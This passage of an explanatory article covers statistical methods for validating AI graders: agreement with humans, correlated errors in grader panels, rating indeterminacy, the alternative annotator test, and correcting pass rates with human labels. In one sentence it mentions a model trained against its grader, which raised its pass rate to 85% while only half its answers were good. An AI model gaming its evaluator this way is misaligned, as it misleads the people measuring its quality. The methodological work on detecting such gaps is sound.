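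A grader's kappa also needs to be compared with the kappa between human raters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) made this comparison on two datasets in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On PandaLM, a set of answer pairs, the best grader reached 0.753 and human annotators reached 0.920. On a set of technical answers with three possible labels, the best grader reached 0.620 and human annotators reached 0.562. The grader kappa of 0.620 is therefore less worrying than the 0.753, although human agreement this low may mean that the items have no single right answer.

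### When the test set lowers the coefficient

Some reliability coefficients need no human ratings at all, which makes them attractive to testers without gold labels. One is KR-20, the coefficient of internal consistency that came out almost the same for Zhu's flawed grader as for error-free verdicts. Its formula shows how that can happen:

KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the total scores)

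K is the number of lines in the checklist, and p is the share of answers that meet a given line. Zhu's checklists had ten lines, about 55% of answers met each line, and the true totals had a variance of about 4.67. These numbers, which all describe the answers, are enough to give a KR-20 of about 0.52.

If the answers were equally good, their totals would differ only by luck. The variance of the totals would then roughly equal the sum of p(1 − p), and KR-20 would be close to zero even for a perfect grader. In Zhu's simulations, the lowest coefficient (0.01) came from such a set, and the highest (0.68) came from a set in which an answer's chance of containing each claim varied from 10% to 90%. A grader with a 20% error rate on the most varied set scored slightly higher (0.457) than one with a 10% error rate on a less varied set (0.451).

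Mistakes can even raise KR-20. If Zhu's grader had made its mistakes independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. Instead, the mistakes tended to cluster in the same answers, which made the totals vary more and raised KR-20 to 0.522. It was therefore partly a coincidence that KR-20 nearly matched its value for the error-free verdicts.

A similar problem affects a more elaborate method. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a model from educational testing to assess seven graders. They gave each grader four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. The model assumes that every answer has a hidden quality q, the same under all four versions, and that

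chance of a rating of at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

Here the threshold b is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of a rating of k or more, and a is how sharply the prompt separates answers on either side of that threshold. Each version of the prompt has its own a and its own thresholds. With a = 2, an answer at the threshold for a 4 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4, and an answer one unit above it has an 88% chance.

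Choi and colleagues derive two main measures of consistency from the fitted model. One shows how much the grader's behaviour varies between versions of the prompt. The other is marginal reliability:

marginal reliability = variance of the estimated qualities ÷ (variance of the estimated qualities + average uncertainty of the estimates)

They require at least 0.7, a convention they credit to the psychometrician Jum Nunnally. They think a lower value suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

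Zhu objects that this ratio depends on which answers the tester chose. If the estimated qualities have a variance of 0.7 and the average uncertainty is 0.3, marginal reliability is 0.7. On a set of answers with half that variance, the same uncertainty gives 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.3), or 0.54, so the grader would fail the test even though it is just as precise.

Choi and colleagues' results give further reason to doubt the cut-off. All seven graders scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's replies were understandable, but a yes-or-no question is a poor measure of small differences in quality, and there may have been few differences to find. When the researchers replaced a three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, GPT-4o's marginal reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95, though the new scale can hardly have changed the model's underlying ability.

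Zhu objects to the fixed cut-off more than to the method. Choi and colleagues vary the prompt, so they can measure how much its wording matters, which KR-20 can't do. Comparing graders' marginal reliability with each other's is also fairer than comparing it with 0.7, provided the graders all rate the same answers on the same scale. Zhu recommends that testers with gold labels also calculate any such coefficient on those labels, which shows what an error-free grader would score.

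### When graders share their mistakes

Testers often take a majority vote among several models, hoping that one model's mistakes will be outvoted by the others. How well this works depends on whether the models make mistakes on the same items. If n graders are about equally accurate, a common summary is

effective number of graders = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The error correlation is 0 if the tester can't predict one grader's mistakes from another's, and 1 if both graders are always wrong together. The effective number is the number of independent graders whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. It approaches 1 divided by the correlation as the panel grows, so with a correlation of 0.4 it can't exceed 2.5, however large the panel is.

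*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this for ten graders, made from five small open models with two prompts each, and for a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied nine models from seven families. Those models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
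|---|---|---|
| Ten graders from small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three leading models were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3%. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have.

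Correlated errors make a second grader's agreement much weaker evidence. A verdict from a grader that is 92% accurate on both kinds of label has a likelihood ratio of 11.5. If a second grader with the same accuracy agrees, the combined ratio is about 132 if their errors are independent, but only about 19 if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Starting from a probability of 50%, the first verdict raises it to 92%. The second raises it to over 99% if the errors are independent, but only to 95% with that correlation.

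These correlations may overstate the graders' shared weaknesses, however, because mistakes in the gold labels also look like shared errors. If 4% of the labels are wrong and each grader is actually right 96% of the time, independently of the others, each will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues added random label mistakes to their data for the small models and found little effect, but those graders made so many mistakes that a few bad labels hardly mattered. When graders are very accurate, a tester should recheck the items they all got "wrong" before concluding that they share a weakness.

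Unanimous verdicts from AI graders are also weaker evidence than they appear. Kohli's nine graders all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items from one dataset, and 90.9% of those verdicts matched the majority of 100 human annotators. If the graders had been independent, with the same average accuracy, more than 99.9% of their unanimous verdicts would have matched. Kohli deliberately included many items that divided the annotators, so some of the unanimous verdicts counted as wrong may be defensible.

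The panel was hardly better than its best member on that dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). Kohli identified the best member from the same items, which slightly inflates its score, and the best member wasn't always the same model. Still, a tester with gold labels could probably do as well by finding the best grader for the task as by using all nine.

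Adding less accurate graders can make a panel more independent and still leave its verdicts worse than those of a smaller panel of strong graders. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker graders to six leading ones, the effective number of graders rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

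Repeated runs of one model are even less independent than runs of different models. Yang and colleagues formed juries from repeated runs and tested them on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead graders. The correlation between the runs' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen 3 models and around 0.7 for MiniMax models. To illustrate how correlation limits the benefit of voting, they report that the smallest Qwen 3 model scored 46.3% alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. This is a poor example because the model was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

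Their predictions for all the juries are better evidence. Those that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 points for those that allowed for the correlation.

Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten graders each judge 100 pairs of answers, a tester might treat the result as 1,000 separate observations. Hossain and colleagues compared this method with a test that counts each pair once. On one category of questions, treating every judgment as separate produced a significant difference in 79% of simulated evaluations, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. The two methods hardly ever disagreed on mathematics questions, where the difference between the answers was presumably clearer. Adding graders doesn't add pairs, so testers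 should calculate uncertainty from the number of pairs.

### When graders share the wrong question

Graders can also agree because they have all answered the same badly chosen question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes such a case from Rodrigues's own research. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. Rodrigues wanted to know whether the error would spread if every agent could read everything its teammates wrote.

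The original grader, GPT-4o mini, received six facts about the trip and flagged every fact that an agent's output contradicted. The average share of flagged facts rose from 28.9% when the agents didn't communicate to 55.4% when they read one another's outputs. Rodrigues attributed the increase to agents adopting their teammate's mistake. But the grader would also have flagged an agent that noticed the mistake and rejected it by writing "the booking agent says Lisbon, but our destination is Barcelona".

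Rodrigues then had three graders from different companies label 1,832 saved outputs again. For each fact, they decided whether the output stated a wrong value as its own, attributed it to someone else, gave the right value, or didn't mention the fact. The results depended on which labels counted as errors:

| What counts as an error | Change when agents read one another's outputs |
|---|---|
| Any contradiction, according to the original grader | +26.5 points |
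| Any mention of a wrong value, according to the three new graders | +20.0 points |
| Only wrong values that an agent states as its own | −2.1 points (95% interval −4.6 to +0.4) |

When Rodrigues counted every mention, the new graders agreed with the original one at a kappa of 0.71. A tester using them to check the original result would have taken this as confirmation. But by majority verdict, 49 of the 50 outputs from agents that had read the booking agent's mistake attributed the wrong city to someone else, and the other gave the right city.

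The error skewed the comparison because it affected the two conditions unequally. Agents that read more of their teammates' messages had more mistakes to report, so the grader penalised the condition that Rodrigues was testing.

The corrected result is less certain than the diagnosis. It rests on only ten trials in which agents read one another's outputs, and Rodrigues has no human labels yet. The three graders agree well about which errors an agent states as its own (a kappa of 0.76), but given what happened with the first set of labels, agreement alone can't validate the second set. In 40 new trials per condition, with two Claude models as graders, these errors fell by 5.1 points when both graders had to identify an error for it to count, and rose by 1.6 points when one was enough. Agents may therefore sometimes adopt a teammate's mistake, but even the higher estimate is far below the original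 26.5 points.

Reading a sample of the flagged outputs exposed this problem. More graders wouldn't have exposed it, because the instructions caused it. Testers can check for the same fault by including items that a literal reading of the instructions would misclassify, such as an answer that quotes a false claim to correct it.

### Questions the grader can't answer

A grader may agree with people on ordinary items and still grade poorly when a question is too hard for it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, the number fell to six, but GPT-4 often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate session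 and then received that solution as a reference, the number fell to three.

GPT-4 was therefore better at math than its grading suggested, and seeing a wrong answer interfered with its grading. If it accepted every correct answer, a "correct" rating in the original set-up would be only 1.4 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, compared with 6.7 times when it had the reference answer. These figures come from 20 trials of a 2023 model, so they shouldn't be used as estimates for current graders.

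A grader's own solution can't help if it is wrong. More recent evidence on problems that graders get wrong is indirect, because *Reliability without Validity* doesn't separate the questions each model could solve from those it couldn't. It found that newer models were much better at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench, where kappa rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, but hardly any closer to human preferences on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). The study also turned off or limited the models' reasoning, which may have hurt them most on hard questions.

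*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 reached up to 88.4% accuracy with access to relevant documents, but when the models had to write a legal judgment, their average score for substance was below 40%. An AI grader's marks also differed substantially from those of human examiners. These results suggest that knowing the law is not enough to write a sound judgment or to mark one, though they don't prove that the same weakness caused both failures.

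A tester can check this by having the grader answer each question in a separate session, then comparing its grading error rates on the questions it answered correctly and the ones it got wrong. If it accepts far more wrong answers on the questions it got wrong, the tester can discount its passing grades on those questions and take its other ratings closer to face value.

Giving an AI grader an expert's correct answer makes grading easier, and the resulting agreement figure applies only to grading with that help. The quiz grader that agreed with human raters on 86% to 90% of answers had the correct answer in its prompt, so those figures are not evidence that it could grade the same quiz without one.

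## Cases on which human raters disagree

Human ratings are a good check on an AI grader when the raters agree. When they disagree, a grader that departs from the majority may be wrong, but it may also have avoided the majority's mistake, read the criterion differently, or given a rating that a reasonable minority would defend. The vote count alone doesn't show which of these happened, so how much a tester should discount the grader's rating depends on why the raters disagreed.

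### Why raters disagree

If raters disagree because some of them were careless, there is still a right answer, and the size of the majority matters. Suppose five raters judge whether an answer is good, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If good and bad answers are equally common, each vote has a likelihood ratio of 4. In a three-to-two split, two votes on each side cancel out, and the remaining vote gives odds of 4 to 1 that the majority is right. A grader that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, so if it agrees with the minority, the odds become 9 to 4 that the minority is right. In a four-to-one split, three votes remain after cancelling, so the odds are 64 to 1 for the majority before the grader's rating is counted, and a grader that disagrees with the majority is probably wrong.

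Raters who have all read an answer carefully can still disagree when a criterion is ambiguous. One may take "helpful" to mean complete, while another takes it to mean short. A grader that adopts the minority's reading has not made a mistake either, because its disagreement with the majority reflects how it understood the criterion rather than how well it can judge. The tester needs to rewrite the criterion and collect new ratings before counting the disagreement against the grader.

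Raters may also disagree because they weigh an answer's merits differently, even when they understand the criterion in the same way and see the same merits. Hume thought two true judges might differ like this without either being at fault. Rereading won't remove this kind of disagreement, and the majority's verdict depends on whom the tester recruited. A grader that agrees with the minority may therefore be competent. But if it always agrees with the same group, its ratings reflect that group's standards and are weak evidence of what everyone else would think.

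Real disagreements mix these causes. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) recorded AI safety researchers discussing why they had scored research proposals differently, and used a language model to classify the reasons.

| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far a proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
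| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Carelessness accounts for 17% of the disagreements, ambiguity for 11%, and differences of principle for 21%. Another 32% come from missing knowledge or conflicting predictions. For example, whether a technique will generalise has a right answer, but raters can't find it by rereading the proposal.

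### When several ratings are defensible

Rating indeterminacy means that more than one rating of an item is defensible, so there is no single gold label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how it affects the usual way of validating a grader. Testers typically make each human rater choose one option, combine the choices into a majority label, and count how often the grader matches it. The alternative is to let each rater mark every option they consider reasonable, forming what Guerdan and colleagues call a response set.

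Suppose five raters judge whether two online comments are toxic:

| Rater | Defensible ratings of comment 1 | Forced choice | Defensible ratings of comment 2 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 2 | Both | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 3 | Both | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 4 | Both | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| 5 | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

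The majority label for both comments is "not toxic", which hides the two votes each received for "toxic". Reporting the three-to-two vote would reveal that disagreement, but the comments would still look the same, even though four raters would accept "toxic" for comment 1 and only two would for comment 2. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters cannot answer "both", nobody can reliably reconstruct the response sets from the forced choices, even if the raters make no mistakes.

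The lost information can change which grader looks best. Suppose a website hides a comment when at least half the raters consider "toxic" a defensible rating. It should then hide comment 1 and keep comment 2.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Matches the majority label | Matches the website's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | Not toxic | Not toxic | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Grader B | Toxic | Not toxic | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

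Usual validation would select grader A, although grader B makes better decisions for the website.

Guerdan and colleagues tested five models as graders on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. They report that usual validation can select a grader that performs up to 34% worse than the one their approach selects. Performance here means the share of comments on which the grader and the human raters would lead to the same decision to keep or hide. But the raters had made forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The result depends heavily on that assumption:

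| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Grader selected by matching the majority label | Best of the five graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The 34% figure corresponds to the fourth row. If the true share is 20% or less, usual validation picked the best grader available. At 0%, one of the alternative measures, based on response sets, selected a grader that matched the human decision on only 6% of comments. The study therefore shows that the best choice of grader can depend on something the tester never asked the raters, not that usual validation is generally a third worse.

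The simplest remedy is to let raters indicate when both ratings are reasonable, for example by adding a "maybe" option. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for selecting a grader as three ratings per item without it. Raters' careless mistakes mattered less than forced choices in these simulations, because the mistakes lowered every grader's measured agreement in a similar way.

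Interpretations of what someone meant in conversation are especially likely to have several defensible ratings. For *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), Han, Shin and colleagues had five models write one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all of them, and trained human raters scored a sample of 60. The grader's average scores for the five models broadly followed the human trends but differed substantially in size. Its faithfulness and correctness ratings diverged from the human ratings especially on non-literal and nuanced interpretations.

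Some of that divergence may come from differences in the criteria, since the human raters scored accuracy, nuance and coherence. Coherence was the only criterion on both lists, and it showed the closest agreement. Han and colleagues recommend using such graders to eliminate weak models, not to replace human judgment. The evidence for even that limited use is thin, because the human raters saw only 12 interpretations from each model.

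### Judging research proposals

In TASTE, the question is which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four experienced researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked a researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

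Before discussion, these held-out researchers agreed with a preference 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among preferences where the researcher reported strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, it was still only 49%, so discussion alone didn't produce the increase. The 68% covers only 65 of 353 comparisons, so the researchers still had no detectable shared preference for most of the proposals.

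The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, no held-out researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which matched between about 41% and 60% of the labels. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, narrowly above chance, and every other model's score was within two standard deviations of chance.

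With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average, so Fable 5's score of 60% could be luck. But its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of skill.

Fable 5's accuracy also differed greatly between two groups of pairs. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score implies that it matched only about a quarter on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often did. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Part of the disagreement therefore came from applying the wrong criterion rather than from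 failing to recognise good research.

The comparison with experts may be unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. The held-out researchers behind the 77% estimate had also revised their scores after a discussion. Baig and colleagues did average each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and let it reason at length, which might partly substitute for a discussion, but only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both of the formats they tried. TASTE therefore shows that a single model predicts the labels less well than researchers who have talked to a colleague. It doesn't show whether a model does worse than a researcher working alone, or how well several models would do after a discussion.

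When a model's agreement with the labels is near chance, its preference deserves almost no weight as evidence of which proposal experienced researchers would prefer. If a grader matches half the labels, equally often whichever proposal is better, its preference has a likelihood ratio of 1. At 60% the ratio is 1.5, and at the experts' 77% it is about 3.3. Near-chance agreement is also no reason to favour the proposal the model rejected. A score below chance would justify reversing the model's choices only if it stayed below chance on new pairs.

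Near-chance agreement also doesn't show that the model is wrong about which research would succeed. The labels record the preferences of ten people, and the benchmark doesn't include the results of carrying out the proposals.

### Can a grader replace one of the raters?

When human raters disagree, even a good human rater won't match every majority label, so a grader's agreement of 70% could be poor or excellent. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the grader with the people themselves. Their procedure has four steps:

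1. Leave out one human rater.
2. On each item, check whether the grader or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters.
3. Test whether the grader does at least as well often enough, with an allowance because human ratings cost more.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the grader agrees with the remaining raters better than the omitted rater does on 18, worse on 20, and equally well on 62. The grader then does at least as well as the rater on 80% of the items, and the rater does at least as well as the grader on 82%. With an allowance of 15 points, the grader needs to be reliably above 67%. Its 80% on 100 items is enough, so it wins this comparison despite being slightly worse than the rater. The full test also uses a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

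Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a grader against at least three human raters on 50 to 100 items. A grader that passes is an acceptable substitute for a typical rater in that group, but both could still be wrong.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to exam-style problems in German law, where human marks vary widely. Three blind reviewers from a pool of five marked each of 45 answers, and the highest and lowest of the three marks differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The person who wrote each problem also marked the answers, and one version of the test used that mark as the reference. GPT-5.4-mini came close enough to that mark to win against three of the five reviewers on human-written answers (a winning rate of 0.60), but against none on model-written answers (0.00).

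Neither rate is precise. With five reviewers, a single win changes the rate by 0.20, and the 95% interval for the grader's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a win requires a statistically significant result and each reviewer marked an average of only nine model-written answers. With so few answers, a grader exactly as good as a reviewer could easily fail to win.

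Other results suggest that the decline is real, although its size is unclear. The correlation between the grader's marks and the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 on human-written answers to 0.64 on model-written ones. All six graders that Nagl and colleagues tested had lower winning rates on model-written answers. But the study compared every grader with the same few human marks, so these aren't six independent confirmations.

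The decline matters because the benchmark ranks AI systems by the grader's marks on model-written answers, and the grader's pass on human-written answers can't validate those marks. The six graders ranked the systems in nearly the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on one grader's peculiarities, but they would also agree if they shared a mistake.

A grader can also pass the test while failing to represent a minority of raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to data in which different people rate different items. The method draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. In simulations with two groups of raters who had different correct answers, a grader that followed the larger group usually passed. One that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated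 the pool. If the disagreement is one of principle, Omar and colleagues recommend testing the grader separately within each group.

### Little to be right about, or hard to get right?

When human raters disagree about a case, an AI grader's rating of it could deserve either less weight or more. The question may have no clearly right answer, in which case neither the human ratings nor the grader's should get much weight. But the raters may also disagree because the question is hard. A competent grader's rating should then get more weight, because careless or poorly informed raters are more likely to be wrong.

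Omar and colleagues' test supports the first view when human agreement is close to zero. By default, they allow alpha to fall by 10% of the human disagreement, which is one minus alpha. Replacing one rater in a panel of three with random noise leaves only one of the three human pairs intact, so alpha falls by roughly two thirds. When alpha is close to zero, that fall is smaller than the one they allow, so random noise can pass the test.

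| Human alpha | Approximate fall with a random grader | Allowed fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.095 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

When human raters' alpha is 0.05, a random grader can pass the test because the humans agree so little that random ratings barely lower the agreement. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, random graders passed only when human alpha was below about 0.1, and the researchers advise against using the test when it is below 0.2. Some of their real datasets, in which people compared AI-generated videos or speech, had alphas of 0.05 or less. On such data, neither passing the test nor disagreeing with the human raters shows whether a grader is competent.

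Ratings can differ widely and still have something in common. The legal reviewers often differed by more than 20 points, yet the reliability of their averaged marks was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They were evidently responding to some of the same qualities in the answers, though with much individual variation. A grader that departs far from such an average is probably faulty, but a similar departure from one reviewer's mark is much weaker evidence of a fault.

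In TASTE, researchers agreed clearly more often than chance on the few comparisons they had discussed and felt sure about, so a grader that can't predict those preferences lacks something the researchers share. On the rest, the human preferences are too weak a standard to judge the grader by.

Disagreement among human raters shows that their ratings are weak evidence, but the first view also goes too far if it treats that disagreement as proof that the grader's rating is worthless. The grader's rating is equally weak only if the grader is no better than the human raters at finding the answer, or if there is no answer beyond what people think. When researchers disagree about whether a technique will generalise, an unusually competent grader could be right while most of them are wrong, but greater competence may not help if the disagreement is about how much novelty matters.

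The second view requires evidence of the grader's competence from outside the disputed items. A question's difficulty alone is no reason to give the grader's rating extra weight, since the question may be hard for the grader too. For research proposals, a tester could run some of the proposed experiments and check whether the grader or the researchers predicted the results better. That would settle some of their factual disagreements, but not how much a proposal's novelty or importance should count.

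## Choosing between excluding, weighting down and correcting a rating

When a tester finds a defect in a grader, the right response depends on whether the error is random, whether the tester can measure it, and whether it will be the same on the answers under test.

| Defect | Response for an average score | Response for a single rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Grade more answers, or grade each one several times | Repeat the grading, or give the rating less weight |
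| Bias of known size that stays the same | Correct the average | Give the rating the weight its likelihood ratio supports |
| Bias of unknown size, or one that shifts between cases | Exclude the ratings, or have people label a sample | Exclude the rating, or have a person judge the item |

### Correcting a pass rate

A grader's passes include good answers that it accepts correctly and bad answers that it accepts by mistake. If the true rate is the share of answers that are good, then

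observed rate = true rate × true-accept rate + (1 − true rate) × false-accept rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) ÷ (true-accept rate − false-accept rate)

Suppose a grader passes 60% of all answers, and a tester knows that it passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The true share of good answers is then (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

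Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the direction of the bias depends on the share of answers that are good. If a grader accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more are.

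The correction is only as accurate as the acceptance rates it uses. In the earlier example of a model trained against its grader, the pass rate rose to 85% while only half the answers were good. A tester who used the grader's original acceptance rates would adjust the 85% to 92%, further from the truth. If a bias may have shifted, the tester has to measure it again or exclude the ratings.

### When the grader is too weak to correct

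The denominator in the formula is the gap between the two acceptance rates, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The formula divides any error in the observed rate by J, so a small J magnifies the error.

A grader that passes 60% of good answers and 50% of bad ones has a J of 0.1, so correcting its pass rate multiplies any error in that rate by ten. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are good. The grader will pass about 55% of them, give or take 3 points of sampling error, and the corrected rate will be 50%, give or take 31 points. For the grader with acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the corrected rate will be 50%, give or take 5 points. The weaker grader would have to rate about 37,000 answers to match that precision. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an even lower average J of 0.05 for the correctness of computer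 code, compared with 0.41 for preferences between chatbot answers.

In practice, the tester also has to estimate the acceptance rates, by having people label some answers. Lee and colleagues give the resulting variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + t² × a(1 − a)/g + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/h] ÷ (a − b)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, t is the corrected rate, and a and b are the true-accept and false-accept rates. People have labelled g good answers and h bad ones. Collecting more AI ratings shrinks only the first term.

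This formula can help a tester decide when to exclude a grader's ratings. Suppose people label 200 random answers, half of them good, and the tester uses those labels to correct an unlimited number of ratings from the grader that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The corrected rate has a margin of error of about 8.9 points, compared with 6.9 points for the human labels alone, so the tester would do better to ignore the grader. If half the answers are good and a grader is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected rate to be more precise than the human labels alone.

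Lee and colleagues found that none of seven graders met this standard on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The comparison is more favorable to the grader if the tester already has suitable labels from an earlier project, because the correction then requires no new ones.

Correcting a grader's ratings with a very small sample of human labels can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a grader checked whether items that language models recommended were really in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the researchers had human labels for only three items that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. They kept the raw rates as their main result. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but an equally small sample could have produced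 a plausible rate that was just as wrong.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) treated this uncertainty more carefully. Its grader judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points, and it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs and repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and simulating new error rates. But none of their labelled pairs came from two human-written reviews. They call the assumption that the error rates also apply to such pairs plausible but untested, and resampling cannot test it.

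### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct many AI ratings with a few human labels. People label a random sample of the answers, and the tester subtracts the grader's average error on that sample from its average rating on the rest. Suppose people pass 50% of a sample of 200 answers and the grader passes 61% of the same sample. If the grader passes 60% of the remaining answers, their estimated pass rate is 60 − (61 − 50), or 49%. This method doesn't require separate acceptance rates, and it also works for numerical scores.

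A refinement known as PPI++ gives the ratings a weight w:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + w × (AI pass rate on the rest − AI pass rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 excludes the AI ratings. The tester chooses the weight that minimises the variance of the estimate. With plenty of AI ratings, the best weight is about 0.63 for the grader that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and about 0.10 for the grader that accepts 60% and 50%. The table gives the margins of error when people label 200 random answers, half of them good.

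| Acceptance rates | Human labels only | Correction formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 6.9 points | 8.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 6.9 points | 69 points | 6.9 points |

PPI++ benefits somewhat from the better grader and hardly at all from the worse one, which does no harm. Including a grader then becomes a matter of degree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, PPI++ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. It also proves that even the original version of PPI++ is more precise than the correction formula.

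These advantages depend on the labelled answers being a random sample of the answers under test. Suppose 75% of the labelled answers are good, but only half of those under test are. If the grader accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, its two kinds of mistake cancel out on the labelled set, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction and estimates 60% instead of 50%. The correction formula still gives 50%, because it uses the grader's separate acceptance rates for good and bad answers, which don't depend on the mix. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which proposes a rival method, confirmed this advantage in an experiment. When the mix changed, the correction formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14 points.

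A tester who can label a random sample should therefore prefer PPI++. The correction formula is better suited to labels from an earlier project with a different mix of answers, as long as the grader's error rates on good and bad answers have not changed. Neither method helps if the human labels are wrong. They also don't help if several ratings of an answer are defensible, because then there is no single true rate to estimate.

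### When the rates differ between systems

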